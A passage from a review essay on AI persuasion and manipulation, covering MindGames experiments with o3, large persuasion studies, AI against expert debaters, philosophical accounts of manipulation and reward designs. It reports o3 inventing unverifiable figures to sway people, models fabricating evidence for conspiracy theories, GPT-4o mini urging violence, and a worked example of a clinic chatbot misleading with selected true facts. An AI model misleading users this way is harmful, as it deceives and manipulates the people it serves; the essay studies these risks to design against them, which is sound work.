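Moore and Cooper designed a game called MindGames to test whether a persuader can find out what another person knows and wants, and then use this to change that person's choice. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect three things, such as the speed of AI development, AI safety and public trust in AI. The persuader knows how each proposal affects each thing, which makes nine facts, but the target lacks four of them. The persuader wins if the target chooses the persuader's preferred proposal.

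The researchers set the payoffs so that the target prefers one proposal at first, would choose a second if it knew everything, and will choose the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts but not certain others. The following example shows this structure with invented numbers. The persuader wants A, and the target values speed, safety and trust equally. The target adds up the effects it knows, which at first are those not marked "hidden".

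| Proposal | Speed | Safety | Trust | Score at the start | Score after two facts | Score with all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (hidden) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1 (hidden) | 0 | +1 (hidden) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | +1 | −1 (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. To promote A, the persuader should reveal that A increases speed and that C reduces safety, but not mention B's advantages. Revealing only the fact about A would leave A and C tied, while revealing everything would make the target prefer B. The planning system of Black and colleagues faced a similar risk, because one of its arguments could give an opponent material for a new objection.

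A persuader who reveals facts at random will rarely win. With *n* random draws, in which the same fact can come up more than once, the persuader has to reveal both useful facts and neither of the two harmful ones. The probability of this is

*P* = (7/9)^*n* × (1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*)

The first factor is the chance of drawing neither harmful fact, and the second is the chance of then drawing both useful ones. The probability is highest for six draws, at 7.5%. Moore and Cooper used a threshold of 10% in their first experiment and 7.5% in the other two.

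### Persuading a rational program

In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the proposal with the highest score based on the information it had. If two proposals tied, it kept the one it had chosen first. It answered questions about its knowledge and values truthfully but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. GPT-4o classified each of the persuader's messages as a question, a disclosure, both or neither, and the program replied accordingly.

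In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the others the persuader had to ask. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 played about 200 games of each kind. The human results came from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), in which 124 people played 202 games with the target's knowledge and values hidden and 199 with them shown.

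| Target's knowledge and values | Games won by o3 | Games won by people |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Shown | 65% | 22% |

When the target's mind was hidden, o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions, while people revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1. The model tended to say too much before finding out what mattered to the target. In the 2025 study, an older model, o1-preview, also did worse when the target's mind was hidden. It won 78% of games when it could see the target's mind but did not do significantly better than the 10% threshold when it could not.

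Moore and Cooper conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind, which they define as using a causal understanding of someone's mental states to plan how to change them. The model could work out which facts to reveal once it knew what the target wanted, but it did not reliably find this out. They acknowledge that it may instead have had trouble planning over several steps or tracking what it had learned, or may have coped badly with a partner that gave so little feedback. GPT-4o's classification errors may also have affected the results. A person checked 74 messages and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be better at asking questions.

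The human results don't fit the theory perfectly either. Showing people what the target knew and valued did not help them persuade, even though they would otherwise have had to ask for this information. Moore and colleagues found that about 40% of the time, people in both conditions asked about everything the target knew and valued, so some may have ignored the information on the screen. People's 29% success rate shows that some can discover and use hidden information, but not that people persuade better when they know more about the other person.

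### Persuading people

In the second experiment, human targets played the role of someone with assigned values and could earn a bonus for choosing the best proposal for that person. In the third, targets judged the proposals by their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

| Experiment | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned values | Hidden | 51% of 43 games | 34% of 44 games |
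| Assigned values | Shown | 66% of 35 games | 35% of 62 games |
| Own values | Hidden | 43% of 23 games | 37% of 57 games |
| Own values | Shown | 94% of 18 games | 54% of 48 games |

When o3 could not see human targets' knowledge and values, it won about half of its games, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. It did significantly better than human persuaders only when it could see this information. Moore and Cooper conclude, mainly from the second experiment, that persuasion does not require planning theory of mind.

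The samples are small because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice did not match the values they were supposed to have. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games in the second experiment and 224 of 370 in the third. In the third, it removed 75% of the games with o3 but 49% of those with human persuaders, even though targets made this choice before talking to anyone. The targets who talked to o3 may therefore have differed from the others in ways unrelated to persuasion.

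Some conclusions change when Moore and Cooper keep all the completed games. In the third experiment, o3 then does significantly better than human persuaders even when the target's mind is hidden (*p* = 0.007), but the advantage it gains from seeing the target's mind is no longer significant (*p* = 0.13).

That advantage is the closest thing in these experiments to a measure of what an accurate user model adds. Subtracting the success rate with hidden minds from the rate with shown minds gives the following differences in percentage points:

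| Target | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 59 | −7 |
| People with assigned values | 15 | 1 |
| People with their own values | 51 | 17 |

The information clearly helped o3 against the rational program. The 15-point difference with assigned values is not significant, and the 51-point difference depends on 18 games and the exclusions. None of the differences for human persuaders is significant. So with real people, an accurate model of the user could make a large difference or almost none.

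### Why o3 did better with people than with the program

People are more cooperative than the program and may volunteer what they want, so a persuader has less need to ask. This explains only part of the improvement. Moore and Cooper calculated what the rational program would have chosen given the information from each game in the second experiment. When minds were hidden, the program would have picked o3's proposal in 2% of games, whereas people picked it in 51%.

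Moore and Cooper suggest that o3 used rhetoric to which the program was immune. But the program was also hard to persuade because it kept its first choice whenever two proposals were equally good. In the second experiment, people made the same choice as the program would have made in 61% of games, a different but equally good one in 20%, and a better one in 19%. They never made a worse one, so persuaders were not talking them into bad choices. Many may simply have agreed with the persuader when doing so left them no worse off.

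The printed conversations suggest another explanation. Persuaders were told only whether a proposal would raise or lower something, but o3 invented further details. It told one person that a tidal energy project would increase local biodiversity by more than 20% and coastal income by 12% in five years. These figures would not have affected the program, and the person could not check them. Moore and Cooper did not measure how often o3 did this or whether it helped.

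It is also unclear whether o3 succeeded by giving people more information. In the third experiment, it revealed about twice as many facts as human persuaders did when the targets' mental states were hidden (5.1 against 2.6). In the second, however, its advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of facts and the length of the messages, and longer messages were associated with less success. But o3's messages were about three times as long as people's, so the effect of length is hard to separate statistically from the effect of the persuader being o3.

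### Adding personal information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring on a much larger scale. Its three experiments included 76,977 UK adults and measured how well 19 language models could persuade people on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

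The researchers personalised the models in three ways:

- They added the user's initial rating and written reasons to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and with nine further details, such as age, education, ideology and party.
- They gave the same information to a separate program that chose among possible replies.

On average, personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. Other changes made more difference:

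| Change | Additional persuasive effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| A model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Choosing among possible replies with a trained program (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
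| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

The computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that most of the literature recommends adapting messages to the audience's values, but that the researchers did not find significant benefits from doing so. The effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, so tailoring does help, but only very slightly. The effect is about as large as the difference of 0.4% of the scale in the tuition-fee trial, although that difference could be due to chance.

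The 0.43 points measure the value of knowing about users in advance. Even without personal information, the models could read and respond to what users wrote over an average of seven turns, so the control condition already included a good deal of tailoring. The comparison between conversations and single messages includes the value of responding to the user, but conversations also last longer and contain more arguments. Researchers could separate these effects by showing the replies written for one user to another user with the same initial opinion.

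Hackenburg and colleagues tested two instructions for adapting to the user during the conversation. One told the model to appeal to the user's moral values, and the other told it to draw out the user's views before arguing. Both made the model less persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. This does not show that understanding the user is harmful, because the models may have followed the instructions badly, or may have used time on questions and values that they could have used to present facts.

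The program that chose among replies works most like the tuition-fee system's method of choosing counterarguments. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations with real people to predict how much a user's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program picked the one with the largest predicted change. With a small Llama model, this raised the persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9. With commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies were more alike.

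This result supports selecting arguments by their predicted effect, provided the predictions are based on data from real users. But it gives little support for a detailed user model. The program's predictions already took the conversation so far into account, and adding the user's personal information improved the choices by less than 1 point. The program probably learned mostly which replies persuade people in general.

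### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that language models persuade people. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI systems with human persuaders. The first three were about UK policies and included a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

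| Human persuaders | Their effect, in percentage points | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

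Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

These comparisons do not test tailoring, because the AI and the human persuaders differed in many ways. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues changed only how fast and how much the AI wrote. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI was limited to about 55 words per message and had to wait 92 seconds, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. It then did about as well as the coached debaters, with a confidence interval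 from −1.7 to 1.6 points for the difference.

The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations, and the limit changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. But the AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write like a person, although its ability to understand the user presumably stayed the same.

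If reading other people well made a large difference, some human persuaders should also have stood out. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 4 points below the AI's average. Differences between persuaders in the same group were small, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those based mainly on facts. But persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have used whichever worked best in each conversation.

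Coaching did not make debaters much more persuasive. They could look at their old conversations, see how far each one had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

### When a system does not have to choose

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims helps. Each claim may add a little to the effect, people may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, or a user who hears more claims may be more likely to hear the ones that appeal to them. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. The last would help explain why personal information adds so little, because a system that can make dozens of claims has less need to predict which one will work.

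Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of changing a particular user's mind, and a good user model lets the system choose claims with a 10% chance instead. The chance that at least one of *n* claims works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance for a single claim.

| Number of claims | Without a user model | With a user model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 12 | 46% | 72% | 1.6 |
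| 37 | 85% | 98% | 1.2 |

The user model doubles the chance of success if the system can make only one claim, but adds comparatively little if it can make 37. If this explanation is right, choosing the right counterargument matters most when users will read only a few. The tuition-fee system usually gave one short argument at a time, so a good user model should have helped more. The trial found no clear benefit, either because it was too small or because the system's estimates of users' beliefs and concerns were too inaccurate.

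An experiment could test this by varying the number of claims and the user model separately. Each system would make either a few claims or many, and receive an accurate profile of the user, another person's profile or none. ToMAP would suit this experiment because researchers can replace its predicted agreement scores without changing anything else.

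## When choosing arguments becomes manipulation

A persuasion system can use its user model to answer a user's real objection or to exploit their weaknesses, and both can raise the user's belief in the persuasion goal. Most people would call the first ordinary argument and the second manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and much of what these systems do falls somewhere in between.

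### The case for tailored argument

A defender of tailored argument could reason as follows:

1. The system influences the user only by giving reasons.
2. The user can assess those reasons.
3. The user's own judgement therefore decides what the user ends up believing.
4. Influence that leaves people's judgement in charge respects them.
5. Tailored argument therefore respects the user.

*The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) supports the fourth step. It treats persuasion, meaning giving people reasons on moral questions, as an essential way of recognising that they are rational agents. Tailoring the arguments seems to strengthen this case, because a persuader who answers your objection has paid more attention to you than one who recites a standard list of arguments.

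The first premise is true only of some systems. An argument graph can contain bad reasons, such as Hunter's example that homeopathy has lasted so long, and a language model can invent evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with a language model that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for them, and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against them. An automated fact-checker rated 22.8% of GPT-4o's main factual claims for the theories as false.

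The same experiments cast doubt on the second premise. When a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards argued for the theories, 26.5% of its claims were false, compared with 11.8% when it argued against them. Yet participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. People might judge the arguments better if they had time to look things up, but a persuasion system's reward normally depends on what the user believes right after the conversation.

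The third premise can fail even if every statement is true and the user reasons well.

### True statements that mislead

Suppose a user with a painful knee asks a private clinic's chatbot about three treatments. The user wants to have less pain in a year's time and to avoid complications. The chatbot's persuasion goal is that the user should have surgery. The figures are invented:

| Treatment | Patients with less pain after a year | Serious complications | Patients who stop early |
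|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Exercise programme | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| Injections | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The chatbot gives the user three facts. Surgery reduces pain for 80% of patients, injections do so for only 30%, and a third of the people who start the exercise programme drop out. The user assumes that people who drop out do not get better, concludes that the programme can help at most 67%, and chooses surgery.

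A user who saw the whole table would reject surgery, because the exercise programme works just as often and has no serious complications. The 80% figure for the programme includes everyone who starts it, even those who stop because their knee has already improved. The user exercised their own judgement throughout, but the chatbot controlled which information they had. Persuaders in Moore and Cooper's MindGames also win by choosing which true facts to reveal.

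Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells you about real, recent plane crashes to stop you boarding a plane.

Costello and colleagues' third experiment suggests that language models can do this too. When they instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share of false claims in its arguments for the conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model still raised belief in the theories, but by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. When it argued against them, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, almost the same as without the instruction.

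Truthfulness accounts for only part of this drop. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory instead, which lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. In the other 85%, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. The remaining false claims may explain some of that effect. But in the second experiment, where the model could lie, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. Costello and colleagues also had the theories fact-checked, and 91% were rated false. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion, and their results suggest that a model can make true claims while misleading people about the conclusion.

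### Three accounts of manipulation

On one common view, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it would be a clear case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle objects that this definition is too narrow, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip or believes an exaggeration has still thought about what to do. Extending the definition to all non-rational influence would make it too broad, because it would then cover shocking photographs of what smoking does to the body, or dressing well for a job interview.

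Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, considers a wider account of manipulation as influence that either bypasses or subverts a person's reason. This account covers a doctor who does not want a 90-year-old patient to have an expensive treatment. The doctor tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. The information is accurate, but the doctor has exploited a known flaw in how people respond to percentages.

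Gorin argues that even the wider version leaves out some manipulation. In one case, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques has concluded after long reflection that life would not be worth living without God. James gives him the most powerful arguments against God's existence, hoping Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. James doesn't interfere with Jacques's reasoning or exploit a bias. Gorin concludes that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons or sound arguments. In later work quoted by Noggle, he describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. James chooses his arguments to get the money, regardless of whether they give Jacques a good reason to die.

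A second group of philosophers regards manipulation as trickery. In *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996), a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if it is focused on something that matters little to the decision, as when the clinic's chatbot gets the user to think about people who drop out. This account does not easily explain why nagging and peer pressure are manipulative, since they can work without tricking anyone. Noggle has since proposed that pressure also works by causing a mistake, because it makes people act against their own better judgement.

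Trickery accounts also differ on whether the manipulator has to know that the reasons are bad. Claudia Mills's version requires this knowledge, which makes it hard to apply to a program that has no opinion about its own arguments. Michael Klenk's account in *Interpersonal Manipulation* avoids this difficulty because it describes manipulators as negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. A designer who rewards a system for changing beliefs without checking whether its arguments are good seems to fit this description closely.

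Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities, in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily discover. The paper cites a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts.

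Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be covert, since the victim usually notices them. For this reason, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against relying on it in every case. Susser and colleagues reply that people who notice an influence can take it into account, so an obvious guilt trip is a failed attempt to manipulate. They also argue that manipulation threatens personal autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* disputes this, arguing that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

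A user talking to a persuasion system can read every argument and may know that the system is trying to persuade them, but they cannot see why it chose a particular argument or what it left out. Whether this makes the influence hidden depends on how much a person has to understand about it, which Susser and colleagues' definition does not specify.

### Criteria for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues identify four things that a definition of manipulation by AI might include:

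- Incentives: changing the user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as though it were planning how its actions will affect its objective. This implies nothing about consciousness.
- Covertness: the user is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the user ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

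They find problems with all four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A program with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive, and a system that has an incentive may never act on it. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Users may be wrong about how a system works, so asking them is a poor test of covertness. Judging harm requires deciding which changes in a person are bad, and this quickly becomes political.

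The tuition-fee system meets the criteria of incentives and intent by design. Its reward rises with the user's predicted belief, and it uses tree search to plan how to increase that reward. A system that used the same search but told users everything relevant would also meet both criteria, so for systems built to persuade, only covertness and harm can separate manipulation from honest argument. Carroll and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems that learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it, such as a video site that keeps people watching. Incentives and intent are more informative for those systems.

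### Four ways of choosing an argument

The accounts agree about some ways of choosing an argument and disagree about others.

| Case | Bypassing or subverting reason | Trickery | Hidden influence | Covertness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor answers a patient's real worry | No | No | No | Open and probably beneficial |
| A system omits the strongest opposing argument | No | Yes, if the user gets a false impression | Yes, if the user expects a balanced account | Covert; harm depends on the decision |
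| A system picks an argument it calculates to be weak but effective | Yes, if it exploits a flaw in the user's reasoning | Yes | Yes, if the user could not easily see the weakness | Covert; harm depends on the decision |
| A system exploits anxiety inferred from a personality test | Yes, if fear distorts the user's judgement | Yes, if the fear is out of proportion | Yes | Covert; the distress is itself a harm |

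Suppose a patient refuses blood pressure tablets for fear of getting dizzy at work, and the doctor explains that a lower dose rarely causes dizziness. The doctor has selected one fact out of many, but the patient in effect asked for it, and the doctor could explain the choice without weakening the argument.

Omitting the strongest opposing argument is harder to judge. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines that Anna wants to convince Bob of her pro-choice position on abortion. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would count against it. She thinks that they would mislead him, so she never mentions them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it:

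1. The persuader wants the other person to accept a claim.
2. The persuader sincerely believes the claim and considers it justified.
3. The persuader knows of true information that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately withholds this information for that reason.
5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect this.

Anna's case is the most favourable one for the persuader because, under the second condition, she is trying to lead Bob to what she thinks is the truth. A persuasion system may lack even this defence. The tuition-fee system argued to some users that the fees should be kept and to others that they should be abolished, and its designers cannot have believed both.

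The fifth condition matters most in practice. People expect salespeople and politicians to present one side, and courts tell jurors that some kinds of evidence will be kept from them. If the knee patient knows that the clinic's chatbot is meant to sell operations, leaving out the complication rate is not rational manipulation, though Breakey adds that it may still be wrong for other reasons. If the chatbot introduces itself as a health adviser, the patient has good reason to expect it to mention the complication rate.

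To pick an argument because it is weak but effective, a system needs separate estimates of how good the argument is and how well it works. The tuition-fee system estimates only how well arguments work. If a poor argument scores well, the system will use it, and nothing in its records will show that the argument was poor. On Mills's account, this may not be manipulation, because nobody knowingly offered a bad reason. On Klenk's account, the system's choice would still be at fault, because nobody checked whether the argument was good. It would be odd if a system could become less manipulative by recording less about its arguments, which is a reason to favor Klenk's account.

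In both the anxiety case and the doctor's case, the persuader responds to a fear. The doctor tries to relieve a fear that the patient has stated, whereas the system infers a fear that the user has not mentioned and benefits if it persists. Hadoux and colleagues used neuroticism scores to predict which concerns about tuition fees mattered to a user. A designer could use the same scores to find the people whom a frightening argument about debt would affect most. Under the trickery account, targeting them would be acceptable if the danger were real and the fear in proportion to it. Susser and colleagues would probably still object, because the user does not know that the system chose the argument for its effect on anxious people.

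### Paternalism and teaching

The fourth premise, that influence respects people when it lets them decide for themselves, also has critics. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when the persuader acts out of distrust in that person's ability to decide, conveys this distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is theirs to make. For example, an adult who has already thought about the risks of climbing may feel insulted if a friend keeps presenting accident statistics, even accurate and relevant ones.

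*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but argues that this is because it goes against the person's will. A persuasion system can express the kind of distrust that Tsai describes without going against the user's will. For example, a smoker who asks a chatbot for help in quitting wants to hear its arguments, but the designers may have assumed that smokers cannot handle the full evidence and chosen the arguments accordingly.

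One could reply that all good teaching involves choosing material to suit the audience. A physics teacher starts with simple cases, leaves out the exceptions, and picks different examples for different pupils. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn, which has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless without it.

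On Breakey's account, putting the most telling evidence first is not rational manipulation, and neither is leaving things out for lack of time. A science teacher can also leave out pseudoscience, because nobody can reasonably expect them to present it. But lack of time stops being an excuse in long or repeated conversations. It hardly applies to AI systems like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and could have used a few of them to present the other side.

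Breakey also proposes a "sunlight test", which a method passes if it still works when the other person knows about it. A teacher can tell pupils that they will learn the exceptions next year, and the lesson works just as well. Anna's method would fail if she told Bob that she was withholding facts that might change his mind, and the clinic's chatbot would fail in the same way. The comparison with teaching therefore supports selecting arguments to help someone understand a subject much more than it supports selecting them to lead the person to a fixed conclusion.

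Manipulation can be objectionable even when it leads to a good outcome. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away, which supports her own decision. Noggle suggests that this may be justified overall, but that it would have been better to find a way that did not involve manipulation. The same could be said of a chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting. In a 2025 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, but he counts many harmless social tactics as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities.

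### What people accept from a persuader

In *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems*, Stock, Guerini and Pianesi asked people which forms of persuasion they found morally acceptable. The study used variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one person's death. In these variants, a persuader urged a bystander to act, using plain argument, a lie, or an appeal to positive or negative emotions. The persuader was a stationmaster for some participants and an intelligent surveillance system for others.

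In the first study, 124 psychology students in northern Italy judged the persuader's messages. *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* (Guerini, Pianesi and Stock, 2014) had described this study earlier.

| Strategy | Judged morally acceptable |
|---|---|
| Plain argument | 57% |
| Lie | 55% |
| Appeal to positive emotions | 37% |
| Appeal to negative emotions | 24% |

Whether the persuader was a human or a machine made no detectable difference, but the situation did. Participants found 35% of the messages urging Alex to push a man off a footbridge acceptable, compared with 47% of those urging Alex to divert the trolley. A second study with 237 Americans confirmed most of these results. Of its participants, 81% agreed that persuasion by a machine is morally unacceptable, but this general attitude did not predict how they judged the specific cases.

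The high figure for lying is surprising. Stock and colleagues suggest that a persuader who lies takes responsibility away from Alex. The lives at stake probably matter too, and people might be much less tolerant of a lie about tuition fees or knee surgery. Participants were also judging what someone said to Alex, and might have answered differently if the system had been trying to persuade them.

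The researchers divided the Americans into three groups. One third saw no moral value in persuasion by machines, 38% were neutral about it but relatively tolerant of lies, and 29% approved of it and preferred plain argument. Stock and colleagues hope that future systems will adapt their strategy to what each person finds acceptable, which could spare people appeals they object to. But a system that did this consistently would lie most to the people who are most tolerant of lies, and they may be no better at detecting lies than anyone else.

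### What a reward for belief change leaves out

A reward based only on belief change does not depend on whether the arguments were true, what the system omitted, or whether the user would keep the new belief after learning more. The knee example shows how this can train a system to mislead. Suppose the user's belief that surgery is the best option starts at 0.2. It rises to 0.8 after the chatbot's three selected facts, but would fall to 0.05 if the user saw the whole table. ToMAP's persuasion reward for the selected facts is

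(0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75

and its reward for showing the whole table is

(0.05 − 0.2) / 0.2 = −0.75

Training would therefore teach the chatbot to leave out the complication rate, even if no designer had thought of doing so.

Belief change also doesn't fully measure how dangerous a system is. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's the Thought that Counts* that a failed attempt to talk someone into violence can still be harmful, because the same attempt might succeed with someone else. They therefore measure whether a model tries to persuade simulated users across 600 topics. GPT-4o mini, for example, tried to persuade a simulated user to attack pedestrians with a wrench.

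### Truth constraints

The simplest remedy is to penalise false statements. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that this would make an honest persuader little less effective, since their instruction to be truthful did not significantly weaken the arguments against conspiracy theories. But the penalty would not change the clinic's chatbot, because each of its three statements is true.

A stricter constraint would also apply to the conclusion the system argues for. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four leading models of the time to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and lowered belief by 14.0 points on average. A model can therefore refuse to argue for a false conclusion even when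 told to. This works for conspiracy theories because most of them are false, but it doesn't help with questions that facts alone can't settle, such as whether universities should charge tuition fees.

### Disclosing the other side

A system could also show the user what it has left out. This is easier with an argument graph, which records the arguments that attack the goal. The tuition-fee system already does this to some extent, since its menus show users objections they may never have thought of. It could also list the best objections it has not answered before asking for a final opinion. The designers would have to decide which objections are best, and putting them in small print to hide them would still count as rational manipulation under Breakey's definition.

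Costello and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that late disclosure works. The model without safeguards raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 13.6 points. After a second conversation corrected its false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending almost 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, corrections did not undo the effect of conversations that argued against the theories, so they did not simply reverse whatever came before. However, participants received the corrections immediately and learned that the first model had misled them. Users who only see a list of omitted arguments may change their minds less.

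The clinic's chatbot could also disclose its method by saying that it chose its facts to make surgery look attractive. Stock and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling people about the aims and effects of an influence strategy made the strategy less successful. By the sunlight test, the lost success may have depended on users not knowing about the strategy. But users may also have dismissed good arguments because the disclosure made them suspicious.

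### Rewarding informed judgement

Designers could instead reward a system for bringing the user close to the belief they would hold with all the relevant facts:

reward = −|belief after the dialogue − belief after seeing all the facts|

The best possible reward is 0. In the knee example, it reverses the order of the two strategies:

| What the chatbot tells the user | Belief after the dialogue | Belief after all the facts | Reward for belief change | Reward for informed judgement |
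|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three selected facts | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| The whole table | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.75 | 0 |

A chatbot trained this way would no longer aim to persuade and would act as an adviser. Designers who want to keep the goal of persuasion could reward only the rise in belief that remains after the user has seen the facts. Hiding the complication rate would then not increase the chatbot's reward, but promoting the exercise programme still could.

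Both versions require someone to decide which facts are relevant and how to present them. That is manageable for three treatments, but the larger tuition-fee graph has 119 arguments, and few users would read them all. With simulated users, people wouldn't need to read them, but the simulated users would have to respond to the missing facts as people do.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what kind of influence they want and, afterwards, whether they approve of the change. This relies less on what the designers believe the facts are. But the knee patient might approve of having chosen surgery because they still don't know about the alternatives, so asking for approval is more useful after the patient has been told about them. Carroll and colleagues also warn that a company may have a financial interest in ignoring the answers.

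In *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, Farag, Brand and colleagues (2022) aimed to make people more understanding of the other side in debates about veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination, rather than to persuade them to change their own view. Before and after a dialogue, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether people with the opposite position have good reasons for it. They also rated those people's intelligence and morality.

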